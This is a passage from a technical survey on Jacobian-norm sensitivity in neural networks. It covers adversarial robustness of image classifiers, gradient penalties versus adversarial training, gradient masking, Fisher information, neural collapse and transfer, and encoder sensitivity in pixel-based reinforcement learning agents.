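| Encoder | Length of g | Margin | Distance to the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 |

B could be made from A by dividing every feature, and every offset in the head, by 10. Its squared Frobenius norm is 1/100 of A's, but the same perturbations fool both. C is as insensitive as B but five times easier to fool than A. D is the hardest to fool, although its gradient is five times as long as B's and C's.

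A Jacobian penalty can produce an encoder like B, since lowering all the scores together is an easy way to reduce the penalty. The classification loss counteracts this up to a point, because smaller scores mean less confident predictions.

The Frobenius norm can still serve as a conservative bound. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, consider how far an attack must move the class probabilities to change the prediction. If that distance is ρ and J is the Jacobian of the probabilities, then to first order every attack of length ε fails when ε‖J‖_F ≤ ρ. This condition is often much too strict, because such an attack moves the probabilities by at most εσ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of J. If J has a hundred equal singular values, ε‖J‖_F is ten times this maximum.

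### Limits on each pixel

Most tests of image classifiers limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. A common limit is ε = 4/255, or 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The worst perturbation then changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. Each pixel lowers the margin by ε|gᵢ|, so the total is

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

and the smallest per-pixel change that reaches the border is approximately m / Σ|gᵢ|. For the toy classifier this is 0.5/12 ≈ 0.042.

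The Frobenius norm adds up squared derivatives, so it doesn't determine the sum of absolute derivatives. For example, two classifiers can both have gradients of length 1 over 784 pixels. If one gradient is nonzero at only one pixel, its absolute derivatives add up to 1, while 784 derivatives of equal size in the other add up to 28. The two classifiers respond equally to random noise, but the second is 28 times as sensitive to the worst per-pixel change. Its pixels' contributions mostly cancel under random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that they all add up.

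### How vulnerability may grow with image size

The largest possible ratio between the two sums is √d, so networks can be more vulnerable to such attacks on larger images. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that in ordinary networks the ratio already grows in proportion to √d at initialization. Their example is a single linear unit connected to all d pixels. Designers usually draw the initial weights with variance 1/d, so that the spread of the output doesn't depend on image size. A typical weight then has size about 1/√d, and the absolute values of all d weights add up to roughly a constant times √d.

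With Gaussian weights, the numbers are:

| Image | d | Length of gradient | Sum of absolute derivatives | Greatest output change at ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 1 | 22 | 0.35 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1 | 310 | 4.9 |

If the pixel values have mean zero and variance 1, the output is typically about 1 in size. The gradient has the same length in both rows, so the Frobenius norm would be the same for both units, even though the second is 14 times as vulnerable.

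Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this prediction ignored how the weights shrink as d grows, which reduces the growth to √d. They prove the √d rule at initialisation for a wide class of deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

Training changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies to a trained network. In experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation weakened and eventually removed it. Average gradient norms were also closely related to measured vulnerability, which supports the first-order formula for small perturbations.

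Gilmer et al. and Shafahi et al. had instead attributed the effect of dimension to the data. If the data are spread evenly over many dimensions, like points on a sphere, then almost every point lies close to a misclassified one. Simon-Gabriel et al. reply that photographs aren't spread out this way. Neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, so the extra pixels should make classification easier.

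The earlier encoder that averages 2 × 2 blocks of pixels supports their view that the growth is a property of the classifier. Each of the four small pixels has a quarter of the large pixel's derivative, so the sum of absolute derivatives stays the same. Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to make a classifier more vulnerable. Independent random weights don't average pixels in this way, and ordinary training apparently doesn't add enough averaging to prevent the growth.

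*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead keeps the input dimension d fixed at 3 × 224² and varies k, the dimension of the subspace to which the perturbation is restricted. The part of the gradient that lies in a random subspace has about √(k/d) of the gradient's full length. To first order, an attacker with a limit on the perturbation's total length can therefore still achieve about a tenth of the full effect in a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, which is much more than a random perturbation achieves.

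### The Jacobian penalty as a defence

In 2019, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether penalising the squared Frobenius norm of the class scores' Jacobian protects a classifier. They compared this penalty with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: ‖J‖_F | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ‖J‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
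| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On the digits, the penalty reduced the norm thirtyfold at no cost in accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it cost 1.4 percentage points.

To check whether the margins were preserved, Hoffman and colleagues plotted the regions a network assigns to each class on random two-dimensional slices of input space through a test image. The Jacobian penalty moved the borders of these regions away from the image. Weight decay smoothed the borders but did not reliably move them away, even though it had reduced the Jacobian norm sevenfold.

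The network with the Jacobian penalty kept its accuracy better than the others when random noise was added to the digits. It also did best under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit, and under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. The penalty alone worked better than adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and combining the two worked better still.

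The comparison with adversarial training was uneven. The training attack took a single step and changed each pixel by at most 0.01, while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255, or about 0.125. Adversarial training usually uses perturbations as large as those in the test.

Hoffman and colleagues report that a stronger penalty can typically double the distance an attack needs without much loss of accuracy on clean images. This doubling is far smaller than the thirtyfold fall in the norm. The networks in this test also had weight decay, and most had dropout, so their norms probably started well below 32.9. The gap would also follow from the margin formula if the scores shrink along with their derivatives.

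They made one preliminary run on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1000 classes, with a ResNet-18. The penalty again helped against attacks but made no visible difference under random noise. They suggest that the network could already cope with noise. This is plausible because the ratio between worst and typical perturbations is 388 for a single margin on images of this size, so a classifier can be nearly immune to noise and still fail under attack.

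### Penalties and adversarial training at scale

Adversarial training and gradient penalties are more closely related than they look. Suppose a network trains on equal parts of clean and attacked images. By the first-order approximation, an attack of size ε that limits each pixel raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss. The average of the two losses is then

loss + (ε/2) Σᵢ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

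as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show. If the attack limits the total length instead, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces the sum, which gives an unsquared version of double backpropagation. Bishop's result for random noise has the same structure, with an average over perturbations in place of the worst one.

For years the penalties nevertheless did much worse than adversarial training on large data sets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, nearly matched adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer with smooth activations, and penalised the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss at clean images only. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which use gradients and some only the network's outputs.

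| Training | Clean images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three attack steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At ε = 4/255, the penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and uses 63% of the computing time. The gap widens at larger ε under a 100-step PGD attack but stays below 10 points. Both methods reduce accuracy on clean images by more than 6 points.

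Like double backpropagation, this penalty acts on only one combination of the Jacobian's rows, and it uses absolute values that match the attack's limit on each pixel. It therefore differs from the Frobenius norm, and the work covered here includes no comparable ImageNet result for the full Frobenius penalty.

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) also changes the norm, penalising the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the gradient of the steepest class score. For the toy encoder this length is √41 ≈ 6.4. The paper reports that a wide residual network trained with this penalty was more accurate and robust on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs, than one trained with a Frobenius or spectral norm penalty.

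Adversarial training is still the basis of strong defences. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a regularisation term to it and reports, for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, an accuracy of 73.77% on clean ImageNet images and 50.24% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The networks and training recipes differ too much to rank this method against the gradient penalty. Adversarial training takes so much compute that the paper did not tune the weight of the new term in every setting, which shows why people want a less demanding method.

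### Gradient masking

Many attacks follow the gradient, so they fail when it is close to zero or points the wrong way, even if an adversarial input is nearby. This problem is called gradient masking. The encoder that looked flat at x = 0 but was steep at x = 0.1 is a small example. A Jacobian penalty encourages flatness only at the training images, so training with one can unintentionally cause gradient masking.

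Overconfidence can also make a gradient-based attack fail. Suppose a two-class network has a score difference of 200 at some image. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The image is no farther from the decision border, because that distance depends on the ratio of the score difference to the gradient of that difference.

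Hoffman and colleagues saw something similar with defensive distillation, an older defence that trains the network with its scores divided by 100 before the softmax. The network appeared robust to single-step attacks and PGD when tested without that division, but it was fragile when they restored the division for the attack.

A small loss gradient can be a misleading sign of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and it classified 0.25% of them correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. On those 25 or so images, the absolute derivatives of the loss summed to 0.03 on average, compared with 3013 over all images. By this measure they were the safest images in the set, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all of them.

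An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average sum of 11.8 on the images that survived the same PGD attack, nearly 400 times as large. Yet it still classified 35% of all images correctly under AutoAttack. Over whole data sets, the averages did separate the two kinds of network:

| Network | Training | Average sum of absolute derivatives | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 3013 | 0% |
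| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 57 | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | ordinary | 3892 | 0% |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 37 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | ordinary | 2408 | 0% |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 34 | 59.6% |

None of these networks was trained with a penalty on its gradients. When training penalizes the norm, a small norm is much weaker evidence of robustness, because training may have reduced it through gradient masking without making the network more robust.

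Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, as though networks reverted towards their initial behaviour outside the training set. Anyone measuring the norm should therefore include test images.

Strong attacks are the usual remedy. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues got past leading masked-gradient defences by approximating the missing gradients. A useful check is to raise ε until accuracy reaches zero, since an attack that never brings it to zero is probably failing for technical reasons. When Hoffman and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-18, it failed to fool the network on some CIFAR-10 images at any distance, and they say that they had not tuned it carefully. Even when strong attacks fail, only a certified bound can prove that a network is safe, and for large networks such bounds are often too loose to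 be useful.

### Smooth activations and curvature

Defenders of gradient penalties reply that masking is avoidable if the gradient can't change quickly. The margin formula can include this condition. Suppose the gradient g of the margin changes by at most β per unit of distance. After a step of length r, the margin is at least m − ‖g‖r − βr²/2, so it stays positive up to

r = (√(‖g‖² + 2βm) − ‖g‖) / β

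For a margin of 1, this gives:

| β | Guaranteed radius, ‖g‖ = 1 | Guaranteed radius, ‖g‖ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 1000 | 0.0437 | 0.0447 |

Making the gradient a hundred times smaller more than quadruples the guaranteed radius when the curvature is low, but increases it by about 2% when the curvature is high.

ReLU networks have no finite β. In the earlier ReLU example with weight rows (3, 4) and (0, 1), the squared norm jumped from 1 to 26 when the first pre-activation went from −0.1 to 0.1. GELU is a smooth substitute that multiplies each pre-activation by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below it. With GELU, the squared norm is 5.4 at −0.1 and 9.4 at 0.1, so a penalty applied at −0.1 already includes much of the steepness at 0.1.

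ReLU also makes the penalty harder to minimise. Its slope is constant on each side of zero, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights doesn't depend on how close a unit is to switching on. Minimising the penalty can shrink the weights, but the gradient has no term that moves a unit away from that threshold.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELUs, which are smooth, and retrained it briefly because the swap had reduced its accuracy to zero. They gave an unaltered copy the same retraining, then trained both networks with the gradient penalty. The ReLU network lost much of its accuracy on clean images and gained hardly any robustness. The GELU network reached almost the same clean and robust accuracy as an adversarially trained GELU network.

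That result is good evidence for the reply because the two networks differed only in their activations and were tested with AutoAttack. It shows that smoothness makes the penalty work, but not that every smooth network is safe. The earlier encoder with the hidden steep slope used a sigmoid, which is smooth, but its large weights made the curvature high.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) provides indirect evidence on curvature by studying attribution maps, which show which pixels matter to a decision and change when the gradient changes. On a small subset of ImageNet, an indirect method of keeping curvature low made the maps about as stable as an explicit curvature penalty did, with roughly a quarter of the training compute. The choice of activation function again mattered a great deal for a ResNet-50, and changing it after training made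 the maps more stable but could greatly reduce accuracy. A stable map doesn't guarantee a stable decision, because when the margin is small, the decision can change while the gradient stays the same.

The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its size. Noack and colleagues trained networks on digits and CIFAR-10 to match the gradients of an adversarially trained network. These networks were more robust than those trained with a Jacobian penalty, even though gradient matching acts on only one row of the Jacobian. The method requires a network that is already robust, so they present it as an experiment rather than a practical defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained substantial robustness on ImageNet without such a network by training the gradient to concentrate on the edges in each image. They did not penalise the gradient's size.

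### Fisher information

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of vulnerability that takes the network's confidence into account. If p_k is the predicted probability of class k, the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input is

F = Σ_k p_k (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J is the Jacobian of the class scores. A small perturbation δ changes the predicted distribution by about ½δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore describes the worst small perturbation, and its trace describes the average effect of random noise. The trace is a version of the squared Frobenius norm that weights the class scores by the predicted probabilities.

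Zhang and colleagues bound the largest eigenvalue by the largest p_k(1 − p_k) times σ₁². The bound needs another factor of 2, because the eigenvalue is 2p(1 − p)σ₁² when there are two classes whose scores have opposite gradients.

Interpreting high confidence as a sign of stability is risky for the same reason as trusting a small loss gradient. Multiplying all the scores by the same number can shrink the eigenvalue, as it can the Jacobian of the probabilities, without moving the decision boundary.

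Their results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. The table gives the average largest eigenvalue and the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Network | Largest eigenvalue of F | Carlini–Wagner attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

VGG-16 is the most robust network both by this measure and under both attacks. But the measure ranks the transformer second, while PGD fooled the transformer more often than any other network. Averaging the inverse of the eigenvalue instead gives the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack. This is a weak reason, because the measure is meant to be independent of the attack.

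Sensitivity is a less reliable guide to vulnerability when comparing data sets. For ResNet-18, the average eigenvalue was 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones. Differences in margins could explain this, since F measures how quickly the probabilities change, not how much they must change to alter the decision.

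### Encoders without a fixed classifier

Many people download a pretrained encoder and add their own head, so an attacker may know the encoder but not the head, and must target the features. If the unknown weight difference wᵢ − wⱼ has length 1, a perturbation δ can change any margin by at most ‖Jδ‖. For perturbations of length ε, the maximum change is εσ₁, so the spectral norm σ₁ is the natural worst-case measure for this attack.

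The perturbation that moves the features most may not affect a particular head. At (1, 1), the toy encoder responds most strongly to raising both input components together, which moves the features in the direction (1, 3). This movement does not change the margin of a head with the weight difference (3, −1), because 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. The margin does change when one input component rises and the other falls. A large σ₁ therefore indicates a risk for heads in general, but the margin formula is needed to assess a specific head.

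Choosing the nearest of several stored examples is also a linear rule. If a and b are the feature vectors of two stored examples, ‖f(x) − b‖² − ‖f(x) − a‖² is linear in f(x), with weight difference 2(a − b). The margin formula therefore applies to image search too, where the encoder determines both the margin and the Jacobian. If training moves all the features closer together, the margin and the Jacobian both shrink.

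*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes such attacks from earlier work. The perturbations were computed from a public encoder without knowledge of the later task, and they remained effective after users fine-tuned the encoder. An existing defense, the fine-tuning method Gen-AF, raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.58% to 62.28% but reduced it on clean images from 81.99% to 68.69%.

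Lei and colleagues try to avoid this loss by combining three encoders. They fine-tune two public encoders on attacked images, partly by keeping the distances between the features of attacked images similar to those between the features of the clean originals. They train the third only on clean local data. The system relies on whichever encoders are more confident about the image.

With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on clean images hardly changed for CIFAR-10 (93.34% to 93.57%) and rose from 66.41% to 94.59% for photographs of house numbers. Much of the gain on house numbers probably comes from training the third encoder on local data. Accuracy fell for some pretraining methods, in one case by 3.8 points, so "zero-sacrifice" is accurate on average but not for every method.

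In their threat model, the attacker works from the public encoder. An attacker who knew all three encoders and the rule that combines them would be harder to defend against, and past cases of gradient masking suggest that defences should be tested against such an attacker. The method also doesn't aim to reduce the Jacobian's norm, so its results don't show whether doing so would protect an encoder.

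Vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, studied three of these models and found that attacks tend to push the internal representations towards directions that the next layer strongly shrinks. The image's content can then be lost even though no layer has amplified the perturbation. Directions with small singular values contribute little to the Frobenius norm, so the norm would be a poor indicator of this kind of failure. It also does not indicate excessive invariance, where the content of the image changes but the features stay the same.

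## Sensitivity, generalisation and transfer

Most people who train a network care more about how it handles ordinary new images, or whether its features suit a new task, than about the worst small change an attacker could make to an image. Less sensitive networks often do better on new images and new tasks, but most of the evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from image classifiers.

### A survey of fully connected classifiers

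In 2018, Novak and colleagues trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks on small photographs. The networks had between 2 and 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, with randomly chosen activation functions, optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and initial weights. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 used the 2160 networks that classified every training image correctly. This selection excludes networks that give every image the same output, which have a Jacobian norm of zero but have learned nothing.

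They measured sensitivity by the unsquared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. This measure therefore describes the whole classifier rather than an encoder's features. They compared it with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. For a network with perfect training accuracy, the gap equals the test error.

Networks with lower norms had smaller gaps on every data set. The number of parameters would have been a poor guide, since the best network on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many as the smallest one that fitted the training images. Novak and colleagues suspect that large networks can fit the data in more ways, which gives training a wider choice of insensitive solutions. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) also favours measures of what a network computes over measures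 of its weights. A function norm kept its explanatory power when the paper pooled different architectures, optimisers or data sets, while a parameter norm could lose it. (A function norm need not involve derivatives.)

Novak and colleagues compared sensitivity near the data and away from it by training a 20-layer network on handwritten digits 128 times and measuring the Jacobian norm along closed loops through the input space. On loops through three training images, the norm dropped sharply near each image. It was higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. On random loops it stayed about constant. The softmax may account for part of the drop, because a network is very confident at its training images, which makes the gradients of its probabilities smaller. But the loops also crossed fewer of the network's linear regions near the images, which confidence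 can't explain.

They then compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting:

| Change | Generalisation gap | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels instead of correct ones | larger | higher |
| Shifted and flipped training images added | smaller | lower |
| ReLU instead of a piecewise linear sigmoid | smaller | lower |
| All images in one batch instead of small batches | larger | higher |

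Each of these changes affects more than sensitivity. The full-batch networks, for example, also used a different optimiser, L-BFGS. Random labels are the clearest case of a single change that both raises the norm and harms generalisation. They raise the norm by forcing the network to separate similar images, and they leave nothing to learn that would apply to new images. Lowering the norm of a network trained on random labels could not lift its test accuracy above chance.

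### Single test images

The norm is also related to errors on individual images. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

The softmax factor q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of the correct class, explains why. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.0099 when q is either 0.99 or 0.01. A network that is confidently wrong can therefore look as insensitive as one that is confidently right. A high norm mostly identifies images about which the network is unsure, and many of these can be found from the predicted probabilities without computing any derivatives.

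### Convolutional networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, tested the same idea on two VGG networks and two ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10. They correlated several measures with the test loss:

| Measure | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 0.414 | 0.116 |
| Variance of the mean output under input noise | 0.648 | 0.381 |

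The measure Novak and colleagues used, in the top right cell, was nearly useless here. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes, for which the softmax makes the norm misleadingly small.

Their own measure, in the second row, adds noise to the image, averages the changes in all class scores, and takes the variance of this average. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax, so the average has no effect on the prediction. After the softmax, the published formula should give exactly zero, since probabilities always add up to 1. The 0.381 must come from a different calculation or from rounding errors.

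One possible reason the mean score works is that its response to noise is a single random probe of the encoder's Jacobian. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is q − y, whose components sum to zero, so plain gradient descent without weight decay never changes the sum of the head's weight vectors. That sum keeps its random initial value, which makes the mean score a fixed random combination of the encoder's features plus a constant.

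Over a wider range of architectures and initial weights, the logarithms of this measure and the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Much of this correlation could come from the scale of the scores. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that dividing all scores by α leaves every decision unchanged but divides the loss by about α and their measure by α². The loss is then proportional to the square root of the measure, as their theory also predicts. A single classifier with its scores rescaled by different amounts would therefore lie on the predicted line, although its accuracy never changed. They do not claim that sensitivity causes the loss, and they note that sensitivity can't reflect errors due to random labels.

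### Geometric complexity and neural collapse

Munn and colleagues study the encoder's features directly and connect geometric complexity (GC), the average of ‖J(x)‖_F² over the data, to neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, a classifier's features for images of the same class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means become equally distant from one another.

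Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure this for two classes i and j by

V_ij = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2d_ij²)

where Var_i is the total variance of the features within class i, and d_ij is the distance between the two class means. Averaging V_ij over all pairs gives a measure of neural collapse, NC, which approaches zero as the clusters tighten.

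The Poincaré inequality described earlier limits the total variance of the features to at most c · GC, where c depends only on the distribution of the inputs. Two inputs can have different features only if the features change somewhere between them, so if the data fill the space between, the encoder must be steep at some of the data. For a linear encoder and Gaussian inputs with covariance vI, the two sides are equal when c = v, because the variation within the data then has the same form as the pixel noise in the earlier derivation.

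Applying the inequality to each class gives

V_ij ≤ c(GC_i + GC_j) / (2d_ij²)

where GC_i is the average squared norm within class i. For the two encoders in the earlier example, with an average squared norm of 4 and class means 15 or 3 apart, c = 1 would limit V_ij to 0.018 and 0.44. Low sensitivity therefore guarantees tight clusters only in relation to the distances between them.

With k equally common classes, the limit that Munn and colleagues state is c times the geometric collapse defined earlier:

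NC ≤ c · GC / (k − 1) × Σ 1/d_ij²

The proof allows for the worst case, in which all the sensitivity falls within one class. If every class is equally sensitive, the class-by-class inequality gives a limit k times lower.

However, tight clusters do not imply low sensitivity. If an encoder responds strongly to pixel noise but the images in a class contain little of it, GC is high while the variance within the class is low.

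### Testing the assumption

Munn and colleagues assume a Poincaré inequality with constant c for the whole data set, but their proof of the result applies it to each class with the same c. The assumption doesn't imply this, because a class can consist of two separate groups with another class in between.

The published bound still holds, because the average variance within classes is at most the total variance. But with a constant for the whole data set, it can't demonstrate collapse. The total variance also includes the variance of the class means, which is (k − 1)d²/(2k) if they are all a distance d apart. So c · GC must be at least that large, and the right-hand side of the bound, ck · GC/d², must be at least (k − 1)/2. The same limit holds for unequal distances. For ten classes, the bound is never below 4.5. At that value, the typical spread within a class is about twice the distance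 between class means.

A useful bound therefore needs constants for the individual classes. These can be much smaller because gaps between classes no longer affect them, though gaps within a class can still make them large. For example, a class may have one input component whose values lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, except for a small share η in the gap. An encoder can return 0 below the gap and 1 above it, and rise with slope 1 across it. Its output has variance of about ¼, but the average squared norm of its Jacobian is only η, so c must be at least about 1/(4η). This is 250 if one input in a thousand lies in the gap. If no inputs lie there, no constant works, because an encoder can split the class in two with zero sensitivity at all the data.

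Munn and colleagues regard distributions with completely separate parts as pathological and note that mixtures of Gaussians satisfy the inequality. But the constant can be very large, at least 70,000 for two Gaussian clusters of variance 1 with centres 10 apart. Handwritten sevens with and without a crossbar, or photographs of a bird in flight and on a nest, might form such clusters.

For their data, Munn and colleagues arrived at c ≈ 1000 by comparing the two sides of the inequality they wanted to check. This comparison gives only a lower limit on c, so it can't test the inequality. They also used this value of c to plot a bound on the error of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, and they describe the fit as relatively tight. With a constant that held for the whole data set, the bound would be at least 76% for their network, which had 10 classes, 1024 features and 5000 images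 per class.

### Which experiments change sensitivity itself

The experiments follow the predicted pattern more closely than the theory requires. Munn and colleagues trained VGG-13 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, with five random starts per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight decay all lowered the geometric complexity, with greater feature collapse and higher test accuracy. VGG-11 and ResNet networks showed the same relation between complexity and collapse on other image datasets.

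Learning rate, batch size and weight decay affect more than sensitivity. Collapse appears late in training, and a higher learning rate takes the network further in the same number of steps. Training made 16 passes through the images with batches of 8, and 512 with batches of 256. Weight decay can shrink the features and tighten their clusters even if the Jacobian plays no separate role.

Munn and colleagues therefore also penalised the Jacobian directly, keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed. Stronger penalties again produced more collapse. This is better evidence of a causal effect on the clusters, although each setting had one run and the penalty was on the class scores.

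In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison by Hoffman and colleagues, directly penalising the norm reduced it sharply but slightly lowered test accuracy, while dropout raised both the norm and accuracy. These results make it hard to argue that a lower norm is generally enough to improve generalisation. They don't rule out a benefit from less sensitive features, though, because the norms were measured on class scores, whose scale can change freely.

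### New classes with few examples

Galanti and colleagues argue that neural collapse should extend to classes the encoder has never seen, provided that it was trained on many classes and that the old and new classes are drawn at random from the same population. If the encoder maps a new class to a tight cluster, a few labelled examples are enough to locate that cluster.

Munn and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on 10 classes of small photographs. They froze the encoder, drew five other classes at random and fitted a linear classifier to five examples of each. They averaged the results over 100 such draws. Encoders with lower geometric complexity on the original classes gave tighter clusters and higher accuracy on the new ones. A VGG-16 tested at three learning rates gave the same result. In these runs they changed sensitivity only through the learning rate, batch size or weight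 decay, and did not test transfer with the direct penalty.

Their bound for new classes also contains terms that can become very large if the means of two new classes lie close together. To prevent this, they assume that each new class is a mixture of old ones, as "dog" is a mixture of breeds. The experiment did not meet this assumption because its new classes differed from the 10 original ones.

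The condition can also work against transfer. Suppose training has reduced every breed to a single point, with all points equally far apart. If the new class "dog" consists of 10 breeds and the new class "cat" of 10 others, V for the pair is 4.5. Five labelled dogs cover at most half of the dog breeds. A dog of any other breed is as far from the labelled dogs as from the labelled cats, so its nearest labelled examples don't indicate its class.

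*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports mixed results. It compares two networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, one with a classifier whose class directions are fixed and equally spaced, and one with a trainable classifier. Both networks have a projector, a small extra block, between the encoder and the classifier. The table shows variability within classes (lower means more collapse) and the average error after transfer to eight other data sets.

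| Network and layer | Variability within classes | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, projector | 0.088 | 84.4% |
| Fixed classifier, encoder | 3.794 | 57.4% |
| Learned classifier, projector | 0.393 | 66.4% |
| Learned classifier, encoder | 2.175 | 41.9% |

Within each network, the more collapsed layer transfers much worse, but the more collapsed of the two encoders transfers better. Collapse on the training classes can remove noise that would hurt any task, but it can also remove differences that a new task needs, and a measure of tightness doesn't distinguish between these effects.

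*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes a weaker condition for encoders trained without labels, in which the features need to collapse only along the directions that matter for the decision. For two classes, this direction is the unit vector u along the line through their means, and the relevant sensitivity is ‖uᵀJ‖², which can be a tiny fraction of ‖J‖_F².

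The other directions matter again when labelled examples are scarce. Suppose two Gaussian classes have 1000 features, each with variance 1 within a class, and their means are 10 apart. A classifier that knows the exact means is wrong about once in 3.5 million cases. If it estimates the means from five examples per class, the error is about 2%, and with one example per class it is 19%. The estimates are affected by variation in all 1000 features, so an encoder with low total sensitivity can have an advantage in few-shot tasks that disappears with plenty of data.

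### Agents that fail to learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from rewards. Many agents that take camera images as input have an encoder followed by a critic, which predicts future reward and trains partly on its own earlier predictions. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) investigated why such agents often fail unless the images are shifted at random during training.

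They recorded 15,000 steps of random behaviour in a simulated running task and trained agents on this fixed data. Agents whose critics trained with shifted images earned an average return of 86.5, compared with 9.2 without shifts. The critics trained without shifts had a training loss ten times lower, because they had fitted their own initially random predictions. An encoder frozen at its random initial weights gave a return of 43.6, which was also better than training without shifts.

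Cetin and colleagues then computed the encoders' Jacobians at 128 inputs. The failing agents' encoders were 2.85 times as sensitive on average, over four random starts. The paper's formula for the Frobenius norm leaves out the square root, so if 2.85 is a ratio of squared norms, the ratio of the norms is about 1.7. Cetin and colleagues also don't report correcting for differences in the scale of the features.

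The failing critics were also less sensitive to the agent's actions. Changing the actions produced about a third as much variance in their predictions as in those of the successful critics. The agents had learned to respond too much to the pixels and too little to their own actions, and a penalty on every derivative of the critic would have addressed only the first problem.

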